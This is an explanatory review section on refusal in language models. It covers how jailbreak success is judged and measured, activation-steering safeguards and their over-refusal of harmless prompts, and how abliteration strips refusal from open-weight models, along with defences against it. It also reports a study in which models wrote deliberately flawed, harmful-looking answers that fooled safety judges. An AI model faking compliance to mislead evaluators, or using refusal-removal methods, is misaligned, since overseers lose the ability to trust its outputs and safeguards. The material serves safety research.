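These scores differ from accuracy because a scorer loses all credit for a prompt if it rates even one harmful response too low. It can therefore rate most responses correctly and still score badly.

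The best scorer was ROUGE, an old measure of how many words a text shares with a reference text, here a known harmful answer. This result was unexpected, but the design of the test probably favored ROUGE. An empty promise is short and an irrelevant response is about something else, so both share few words with the reference. ROUGE also needs a harmful reference answer for every prompt. Most steering studies don't have these answers, and researchers shouldn't create them lightly.

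Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier partly on ROUGE's ratings, and it scored 0.896. The classifier had a large advantage on the team's own benchmark but almost none on HarmBench's human labels, which another team collected. It matched those labels 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for HarmBench's own classifier.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing scoring methods on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts. The team had removed responses with stock refusal phrases and labelled the rest as successes only if they showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely. The existing methods were between 29% and 81% accurate. The team's own method, which extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging them, was 97.27% accurate.

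Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. Labelling every response a failure would be 77.88% accurate. One of the eight methods, a phrase list followed by Llama Guard, got exactly that score and found none of the successes. The least accurate method found 72 of the 73, but it counted most of the failures as successes because it treated willingness to answer as a complete answer.

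*JailMeter* also has an advantage in this comparison because it was designed around the same definition of success as the labels. That definition suits a study of whether an attacker gets everything they asked for, but a study of harm might reasonably count a partial answer as a success.

### How far judges agree

When two judges label the same responses, some of their agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

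κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the share of responses on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. If two judges each label 90% of responses as refusals, chance alone gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement. Judges who agree on 91% then have a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5.

In their May 2026 audit of open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas used a Llama model and a Qwen model as judges to label every response. The over-refusal rates from the two judges' labels were almost perfectly correlated across models (*r* = 0.990), and their kappa was 0.847. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. One judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that began with a warning.

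The low correlation may exaggerate the problem, because many of the harmful-compliance rates were close to zero, where small disagreements can change the ranking of the models. But a tenfold difference for the same model is still serious.

One of the two authors also read 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts should total at most 50, because a person can't agree with both of two conflicting labels, but they total 88. They would make sense if the check treated refusals and safe answers as the same label, since some of the judges' labels would then no longer conflict. We can't tell from the figures as reported which judge is better.

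Other studies found closer agreement on harm. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a Claude model on 92.1% of responses (κ = 0.772) and with a Gemini model on 89.8% (κ = 0.700). *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports nearly the same kappa for unsafe compliance (0.67) as for refusal (0.65). In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges agreed with the main judges on 94–95% of refusal labels and 85–91% of compliance labels, and switching judges changed the compliance rate by at most 0.65 percentage points. Harm is often harder to judge than refusal, but how much harder depends on the responses and the instructions.

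*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance in many settings. The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out ordinary refusals, so the result applies to hard cases, not to responses in general. More worryingly, for some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so adding more judges may not help.

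The paper recommends multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm. This corrects for false alarms but not for cases the judge missed. It would lower the refusal rate from the phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* from 28.5% to 26.5%, further from the true 47%. Researchers also need human labels for some of the unflagged responses to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

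Judges have the most trouble telling whether harmful content is correct. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers instructed more than 80 models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. These answers fooled all the popular judges they tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Some models also faked answers when they had the option to refuse. A high harm score after steering therefore does not prove that the model gave usable help.

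Linear probes on the activations could detect deliberate errors. But steering changes the activations that a probe reads, so researchers would have to check that the probe still works.

### The same intervention under different system prompts

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate would depend on the test conditions. On HarmBench, the abliterated Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. This prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but that instruction alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to an abliterated Qwen 7B, the rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

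They then tried twelve system prompts on each of these two models. The success rate averaged 30.0% for the Llama model, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for the Qwen model, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The Llama model seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, though the team says explaining why would take a more systematic study.

Both figures for the Llama model are correct. The lower one applies if the default prompt stays in place, while the higher one is more relevant to an open-weight model whose user can leave the prompt out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about attacks and model safety rest on comparisons between success rates that measure different things. Comparing one method's 22.6% with another's 79.9% would be an example if only the first test had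 used the default prompt.

### Sampling error

A refusal rate measured on 100 prompts would probably differ a little on another 100 of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this difference is likely to be. The interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of prompts. For 90 refusals in 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.03 and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

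This formula fails for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in refusal studies. For 100 refusals in 100 prompts it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail to refuse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative. With *z* = 1.96, it is

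[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 90 refusals in 100, this gives (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. For 100 in 100, it gives about 96% to 100%. The error bars in the 2024 study show one standard error on either side, so they are about half as long as 95% intervals.

These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Near-copies, which are common in some published prompt sets, make the intervals too narrow because they add less information than independent prompts would. The intervals also leave out errors by the judge and the effect of the system prompt. On the 159 prompts used for the abliterated Llama 2 7B, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of less than four points, far smaller than the 23-point standard deviation between system prompts.

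### Comparing steered and unsteered models

If researchers test a steered and an unsteered model on separate samples of 100 prompts and both refusal rates are around 90%, a difference of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance. They can detect smaller differences by giving both models the same prompts, because a paired comparison cancels out variation in how hard the prompts are to refuse.

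Suppose the unsteered model refuses 82 of 100 prompts and the steered one refuses 90. If we treat the two sets of results as separate samples, the increase of 8 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 18, so steering may have had no effect. But suppose we also compare the results prompt by prompt and find that steering turned nine answers into refusals and one refusal into an answer. If steering had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

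The paired test requires the outcome for each prompt, which published totals don't provide. A reader who sees only 82% and 90% can't tell whether 10 outcomes changed or 28. With 18 changes towards refusal and 10 away from it, the totals would be the same but the evidence would be weak.

Pairing doesn't correct for a judge that makes different errors on steered text. Researchers can check for this by having people label a random sample of responses from each version of the model, without knowing which version produced them, and then calculating the judge's error rates for each version.

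## Steering as a safeguard, and its side effects

A developer can add a refusal direction to a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests that it still answers after training. But if the steering is always on, the model also refuses harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, steered seven open-weight chat models this way. The models refused 77–100% of harmful prompts, but also 46–99% of ordinary instructions, up from 0–5% without steering.

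Constant steering can damage other abilities too. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constantly steered Qwen model resisted every jailbreak tested, but its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. A Llama model's accuracy fell less, from 81% to 65%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts it answered fell from 92% to 4%.

A useful safeguard therefore has to steer selectively. Most designs fit one formula:

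**x** → **x** + α *g*(**x**) **r**

As before, **r** is the refusal direction and α is the strength. The gate *g*(**x**) is a number computed from the activation that sets how much steering to apply. The activation is unchanged when *g* is 0, and constant steering is the case where *g* is always 1. The model over-refuses if the gate opens for a harmless prompt, and the safeguard has no effect if the gate stays shut for a harmful one.

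### Deciding when to steer

Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed conditional activation steering (CAST), which turns steering either on or off. It needs a second vector, the condition vector **c**, which represents a type of prompt. They estimated **c** from 4,050 machine-generated harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

When a prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation onto **c** and takes the cosine similarity between the activation and that projection. This works out as

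|**x** · **c**| / (|**x**| |**c**|),

which is the ordinary cosine similarity between **x** and **c** without its sign. (In practice, the team also applies a non-linear function to the projection.) The gate opens if the result is on the chosen side of a threshold. With **c** = (0.6, 0.8), the harmful average (4, 3) from earlier scores 0.96 and the harmless average (1, −1) scores 0.14, so any threshold between the two separates them. CAST checks only the prompt. If the gate opens, it adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer.

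Across the seven models, CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 19–81% to 70–91%, while the rate for harmless prompts stayed between 1.8% and 6.8%. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers trained it to refuse, refused 76% of the same harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones.

This test was easier than it looks, because the team generated the harmful training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench prompts and then tested on SORRY-Bench. Even a low error rate also produces many wrongful refusals when most requests are harmless. The best-performing model refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, it would refuse about 24 harmless requests for every harmful one it refused.

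Developers can also combine conditions. The team built rules such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal advice, and made a model answer only health questions by reversing the comparison. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others.

### Deciding how hard to steer

CAST applies the same steering strength to every prompt that meets its condition, but some jailbreaks need stronger steering than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSteer* that the further a jailbreak moves an activation against the refusal direction, the more steering it takes to restore refusal. Their method measures this distance and sets the strength accordingly.

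The method starts from two differences between mean activations. The rejection direction is the mean for harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean for harmful prompts that it answered. What the team calls the harmfulness direction is the mean for harmless prompts that the model answered minus the mean for harmful prompts that it answered, so it actually points towards harmlessness. The prompts in the first contrast are all harmful and those in the second were all answered, which should help to separate harmfulness from the model's response.

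For each new prompt, AdaSteer calculates the activation's position along the rejection and harmfulness directions, relative to the average for harmful prompts that the model answered. It then uses a fitted linear function to set the amount of steering towards refusal from the position along the rejection direction, and another to set the amount of steering towards compliance from the position along the harmfulness direction.

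Zhao, Guo and colleagues needed the second measurement because harmless prompts also lie on the non-refusing side. In their Llama model, harmless prompts averaged between −41 and −51 along the rejection direction. Six of the seven kinds of jailbreak were further from refusal, between −64 and −75, but the seventh was at −26, closer to refusal than the harmless prompts. Along the harmfulness direction, all seven kinds of jailbreak were negative and the harmless prompts were positive.

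Both pushes act along the same line, although the paper describes this as steering in two directions. According to its formula, the compliance vector is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction. The second direction therefore matters mainly because it helps set the net strength. One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this. Replacing the compliance vector with the reversed rejection vector barely changed the Llama model's resistance to jailbreaks (from 91.9% to 92.1%), and the model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

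| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless but sensitive-looking prompts answered | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% → 92% | 94% → 98% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% → 92% | 95% → 91% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% → 86% | 86% → 93% | 48.3% |

The last column compares the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, where 50% means no change. The paper gives the unsteered Llama model's average resistance as 38%, but the model's seven individual results average about 45%. AdaSteer reduced over-refusal in two of the three models, which constant steering towards refusal could not do. The team tuned the method on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test prompts, and did not test models with more than 14 billion parameters.

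### Predicting an unsafe answer

A harmful request needs no extra safeguard if the model is already going to refuse it. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, therefore built a gate, SafeSwitch, that predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. It uses two probes, both small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

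*p*(unsafe answer) = *p*(harmful request) × *p*(compliance)

If a request is 90% likely to be harmful and the model is 10% likely to comply, the score is 0.09 and SafeSwitch does not intervene. If the model is 80% likely to comply, the score rises to 0.72 and SafeSwitch intervenes. SafeSwitch waits until the model has written three tokens, because the start of an answer helps to predict compliance.

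SafeSwitch changes the model's output head instead of adding a refusal direction to the activations. The output head is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The team trained an addition to this matrix on refusals written by GPT-4, each with an explanation, and SafeSwitch applies the addition only when the gate opens. The method is closely related to activation steering because it uses the same kind of gate.

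In four models, SafeSwitch reduced compliance with SORRY-Bench's harmful requests from 58–81% to 7–11%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, and scores for following ordinary instructions fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points. The main side effect was over-refusal. The share of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts that the models answered fell by 9 to 23.5 percentage points. The probe's false alarms included questions about historical events, and about games and films involving battles or crime.

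The safety gains also depended on the training data, and were much smaller on unfamiliar requests than the main results suggest. The team trained and tested the refusal head on requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. Without SafeSwitch, the Llama model complied with 58.1% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. SafeSwitch cut this to 6.6% when the training data included SORRY-Bench, but only to 29.6% when it did not.

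### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

Each of these methods can mistake a harmless prompt for a harmful one. AlphaSteer tries to limit the damage by calculating a correction that comes out close to zero for harmless activations. Suppose that harmless activations always lie along (1, 0), so their second number is zero. A correction that depends only on the second number cannot affect them:

**x** → **x** + *x*₂ **r**

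With **r** = (3, 4), the harmless activation (5, 0) stays where it is. Adding **r** once to the harmful activation (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5).

Real harmless activations extend in many directions, but in some of them they extend very little. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from harmless prompts, find these nearly unused directions, and build a matrix **P** that keeps only the part of an activation lying along them. The unused directions are called the null space. The team then fits a second matrix, **M**, so that **MPx** is as close as possible to **r** for harmful prompts. The steering step is

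**x** → **x** + α**MPx**

The fit has the same target, **r**, for every harmful prompt, so the correction is always a number times **r**. AlphaSteer is therefore a case of the general formula, with *g*(**x**) = **w** · **x** for a fitted vector **w** that is almost perpendicular to the harmless activations. In the two-number example, **w** is (0, 1).

This gate has no threshold, so small errors have small effects. A harmless activation at (3, 0.2) moves only to (3.6, 1). But the guarantee also covers harmful prompts whose activations look harmless. If a jailbreak moves a harmful prompt's activation to (4, 0), the correction is zero at any strength.

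Sheng and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful AdvBench questions, each disguised with seven kinds of jailbreak. Average resistance rose from 48% to 92% in a Llama model, from 21% to 97% in a Qwen model and from 25% to 98% in a Gemma model. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered fell by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and scores on two mathematics tests changed by at most three points. The weakest result was the Llama model's 63% resistance to requests written in cipher. The team says the method's effectiveness on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

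### Refusals that offer an alternative

Even an appropriate refusal may not help the person who asked. As developers moved from flat refusals towards safe, helpful responses, steering researchers tried to do the same. *ALTSTEER* uses a refusal vector and an "alternative" vector. The alternative vector is the difference between refusals that give a reason and a safe suggestion and refusals that give neither. *ALTSTEER* subtracts any component along the refusal vector from the alternative vector, so that steering towards suggestions does not also change how strongly the model refuses.

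The two strengths change as the model writes. At token *i* of a maximum of *T*,

refusal strength = *a*(1 − √(*i*/*T*)), alternative strength = *b*(1 + √(*i*/*T*)),

where *a* and *b* are the starting strengths. A quarter of the way through, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative has grown by half. The model thus tends to decline first and make suggestions afterwards.

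The gate opens when the activations point towards refusal on average, so it mainly responds to requests the model already tends to refuse. ALTSTEER is therefore more a way to improve refusals than a defence against jailbreaks. In a Llama model, refusal rates on four sets of harmful prompts changed by about one point at most.

Steering raised the share of the Llama model's responses that included an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. But it also raised the share of alternatives that contained harmful information from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying these figures shows that about 2% of all responses to harmful prompts contained an unsafe alternative before steering, and about 13% did afterwards. That increase is a serious drawback, even though the refusals became more helpful. The Qwen model already offered alternatives in about 90% of its responses, and steering slightly reduced the share that were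 safe.

### The same methods in other hands

*ALTSTEER* also compares several of these methods on the same two models. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Llama 3.1: safe prompts answered | Llama 3.1: GSM8K | Qwen 2.5: safe prompts answered | Qwen 2.5: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6 | 74.6 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
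| CAST | 87.6 | 0.4 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

CAST almost eliminated correct answers to mathematics problems, because its gate treated many of them as harmful. Sheng and colleagues found the same, with 0% accuracy in all three of their models. A gate tuned only to separate harmful prompts from general instructions can easily have this fault. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the collateral damage of interventions on activations, also tunes CAST to separate harmful and benign prompts. If the benign prompts include few mathematics problems, this tuning hardly penalises a gate that opens for all of them.

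*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem with using CAST to reduce toxic text. The gate often stayed shut, especially in a small Gemma model, which kept its abilities but became only slightly less toxic. CAST's results seem to depend heavily on how researchers set the gate.

All three papers also propose their own methods, and a team may tune its own method more carefully than a rival's. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B resisted the same role-playing jailbreak 92% of the time in *AdaSteer* but only 25% of the time in *AlphaSteer*, although both teams used GPT-4o as the judge and have three authors in common. With CAST, Gemma 2 9B resisted that jailbreak 8% of the time in *AdaSteer* and 91% of the time in *AlphaSteer*. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers. The mathematics failure is convincing because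 two teams found it independently and the effect was very large.

### Images and video

Models that accept images and video often get less safety training on those inputs than on text, partly because harmful examples are harder to collect. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction estimated from text also works for images. Steering three models along this direction usually made them refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, but it also caused many false refusals. In the worst case, a Gemma model refused 96.4% of safe images.

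The activations for both safe and unsafe images already pointed towards refusal because of something images have in common. To remove this shared part, the team averaged the activations for randomly coloured images with no meaningful content and subtracted the average from each new activation. Safe and unsafe images then separated much better along the refusal direction.

Their method, MARS, steers only if the dot product of this corrected activation with the refusal direction is positive. It moves the activation along that direction by the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for harmful text and one for harmless text. Suppose the corrected activation is (2, 1), the harmful average is (4, 3), and the harmless average is (1, −1). The harmless average is closer, at a distance of 2.24, so MARS moves the activation 2.24 along the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), to about (3.34, 2.79). Limiting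 the distance is meant to keep the activation in a region that the text examples cover.

D'Incà and colleagues report safety gains in five models, including a 59.4-point increase in Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks, with little loss of general ability. In their initial tests, they identified refusals by matching stock phrases, which can exaggerate the effect of steering.

### When steering for another purpose weakens refusal

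Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their tone or the form of their answers, and this can accidentally weaken refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites *The Rogue Scalpel: Activation Steering Compromises LLM Safety* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025).

Later studies measured how large the effect can be. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In its main example, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a trait with no obvious connection to harm raised the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully from 4% to 42%. The example does not show how common such large increases are.

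The loss of refusal correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Geometry may explain this. Suppose a developer steers along **v** = (0.6, −0.8), intending only to change a model's style. The cosine similarity between **v** and the refusal direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8) is −0.28. Adding 5**v** moves the harmful average from (4, 3) to (7, −1) and lowers its dot product with **d** from 4.8 to 3.4, so the style change also pushes the model away from refusal.

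*Steering Externalities* (2026) found a similar effect in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with vectors estimated entirely from benign data. Steering made refusal phrases less likely at the start of the answer and moved the activations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones. The models answered more harmful requests without any jailbreak, and jailbreaks worked better too. When attackers adapted their prompts to the steered model, they succeeded up to 99% of the time, a rate that combines the effects of the steering and the attack.

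A developer could subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction, as *ALTSTEER* does with its alternative vector. This should help, but it can't guarantee safety, because later layers mix directions that were perpendicular earlier, and refusal may depend on more than one direction.

The original model's safety results therefore do not carry over to a steered version. *Steering Externalities* recommends red-teaming steered systems, where testers try to make them misbehave. Developers need to test with the same vectors and strengths as the finished product, and should repeat the tests after changing either. Steering can affect responses to both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the tests should include both, along with harmless requests and ordinary tasks. A team that tested CAST only on harmful prompts and general instructions would have missed its failure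 at mathematics.

### Who can keep the safeguard in place

A company that hosts a model can apply selective steering to every request. Its users can't turn the steering off, although they can still look for prompts that get past the gate. Without retraining the model, the company can change the gate when a new jailbreak appears, make it stricter for one service than another, or switch it off if it blocks too many harmless requests. Selective steering can add little computation. CAST checks each prompt once, and ALTSTEER needs no second pass to rewrite the answer.

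The company can also use the gate without steering. When the gate opens, the company could return a fixed refusal, send the conversation to a stricter model or use a separate classifier to check the answer. Steering lets the model write a refusal suited to the request, but the gate still causes most of the errors. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends further checks on the output, partly because someone could reverse a safety direction to make a model less safe. A hosting company can prevent its users from doing this by keeping control of the activations.

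Someone who releases a model's weights cannot ensure that users keep a steering safeguard in place. CAST, for example, protects a model only while the steering code is running. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without that code, even if the releaser makes it the default or the licence requires it. Building the steering into the released model would make it harder to leave out by accident, but a determined user could still alter the model. A releaser who wants protection that lasts after the download has to rely on other measures, such as training that makes refusal harder to remove from the weights.

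## What removable refusal means for open-weight models

Removing refusal from current open-weight models is quick and cheap, which puts training meant to make it harder at a disadvantage. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama models in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told them that removing safeguards used to take an informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

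Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because existing copies still work and their owners can still share them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible. A safeguard in released weights has to withstand removal methods invented after the release, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

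### Refusal and dangerous knowledge

Removing refusal gives people access to what a model learned in training but would have declined to share. It doesn't teach the model anything new. The bakery's chatbot from the earlier example knows the biscuit recipe, so without refusal it gives the recipe away. If the chatbot had never seen the recipe, it would probably invent one once refusal was removed.

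Some published safeguards aim to stop attackers from retraining a model for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) finds that methods much simpler than retraining often got past these safeguards, because the harmful knowledge was already in the model and only refusal kept the model from sharing it.

Removing refusal makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, but how much damage it can do still depends on its ability. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on writing attacks for known flaws in web browsers, and it succeeded in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the tests. Both results appear in 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news report.

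Open-weight models are becoming more capable. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they lag less than a year behind the leading closed models. The same edit to the weights that removes refusal will expose more dangerous abilities in next year's models than in this year's. Developers who want to know the worst a release could do therefore have to test the model with its refusals removed, because a high refusal rate is very little evidence of what it can do without them.

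### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News. The story also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site outnumber those altered by other methods.

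The publication Transformer reported a count of more than 6,500 models for July 2026. That count included any model with one of three labels, only one of which was "abliterated", so it can't be used to measure growth since May.

The developer of one popular removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. These are his own figures. People and automated systems can download the same model many times, so the number of users may be far below 13 million. There may also be fewer than 3,500 distinct models, because uploaders often post several versions of one model.

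People can also use an altered model without downloading it. At the start of September, Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Palo Alto startup had launched its latest model, a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Z.ai had released the original in August. Customers reach the altered model through a web browser or from their own software, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, so they need no special hardware.

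A hosted service makes an altered model easier to access, but it also creates a point of control that downloaded files lack. The startup could check who its customers are, monitor what they ask and cut some of them off. It offers a moderation layer that customers can use to set their own limits, and it is working on ways to prevent violence. At the time of the report, it had no robust identity checks.

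### What is known about harm

Counts of models and downloads measure supply and interest. They don't show how many people were harmed, or whether anyone was.

Tests show that altered models will respond to very dangerous requests. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism compared open and closed models on a counterterrorism benchmark, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on the abliterated ones. The Financial Times and the security company Alice also got answers about weapons and malware from altered models. But a compliant response can still be wrong, and a correct answer matters less if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

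Evidence from actual use is anecdotal. WXXI News describes accounts on X whose owners said they had made pornography with abliterated models. In a chat room that supported the Islamic State group, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get an AI model to help with scam calls, and another recommended a removal tool. Most of this is self-reported, and "uncensored" need not mean abliterated. None of the cases shows that a crime succeeded because of an altered model.

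People have also used chatbots with their safeguards intact to plan mass violence, so even a confirmed case involving an altered model wouldn't by itself show how much difference the missing refusals made. But altered models usually run on people's own computers, where the developer can't see what users ask. Harm could be fairly common without being documented, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance.

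### Hardening refusal before release

Most defences try to make refusal survive an attempt to remove it. They differ in which part of the attack they disrupt.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews two defenses that change how the model refuses. Extended-refusal training spreads refusal over many tokens, so removing the signal in one place should leave the rest. In an ordinary refusal, the first few words largely settle the outcome, and an attacker can concentrate on the activations that produce them. DeepRefusal removes refusal directions while fine-tuning the model to refuse, so the model has to relearn refusal using whatever else its activations contain.

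The evidence for both is limited by how researchers tested them. According to *INSEP*, which surveys earlier defences, the tests of extended refusal relied on the standard estimate of the refusal direction, and studies of earlier defences generally used at most one abliteration-type attack. A defence that stops a familiar attack in such tests may still fail against someone who knows about the defence and changes the attack.

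Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the removal of refusal during training so that the model learns to refuse despite it. ART reduced the success rates of the attacks they tested by a modest 10–20%. Russinovich notes that variants of the attack still succeeded 49–68% of the time in Kuo and colleagues' own evaluation.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers looking for the refusal direction but leaves the refusal mechanism unchanged. It alters a few of the model's neurons so that harmful prompts produce a large extra signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless prompts then mostly finds this decoy signal instead of the refusal direction.

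In the two-number example, the harmful and harmless averages differ by (3, 4), which lies exactly along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the decoy adds (−40, 30) to every harmful activation. The difference becomes (−37, 34), and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction falls from 1 to about 0.10. The estimated direction is now wrong, but whether refusal survives also depends on what later layers do. The team therefore trains the decoys against a simulated attack, so that removing the estimated direction changes the model's output little.

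The decoys take about two minutes to train on one graphics processor, which is 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences in the comparison need. In Llama 3 8B, they cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% in all six model families tested.

### Blurring harmful and harmless

INSEP, which researchers at JPMorgan Chase proposed in November 2026, goes after the contrast that every difference-in-means estimate depends on. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. The measure it tries to reduce is

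separability = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances around those averages. In the two-number example the averages are 4.8 and −0.2. If both variances are 1, separability is 25/2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages within 1 of each other and leaves the variances alone, it falls to 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap. The model can't cheat by shrinking all its activations. Halving them would divide the top and bottom of the fraction by four and leave the ratio unchanged.

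Each training step concentrates on the prompts that are currently easiest to separate. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. If this works, refusal has to depend on something that removing the estimated direction doesn't affect.

Several of the selective safeguards for hosted models decide when to act by measuring how far an activation points towards harm or refusal. They could work poorly on a model trained to hide this information, which may be a drawback for developers who also want to steer. *INSEP* does not test the combination.

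The team compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five published attacks. The table shows some results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 after the attack. The last column gives the lowest of three scores: the share of responses that were coherent, the share that addressed the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

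| Defence | Average harm over five attacks | Harm under the most successful attack | Lowest quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| LAT (training against disturbed activations) | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| AMRA (scrambled refusal signals) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

AMRA has the lowest harm scores here and would rank first on harm alone, but nearly half of its responses were incoherent or failed to address the question. *INSEP* therefore combines harm, quality and general knowledge in one score, where 1 is best. Across the eight models, INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 for no defence. Each of the other six defences scored below the undefended model in at least one case.

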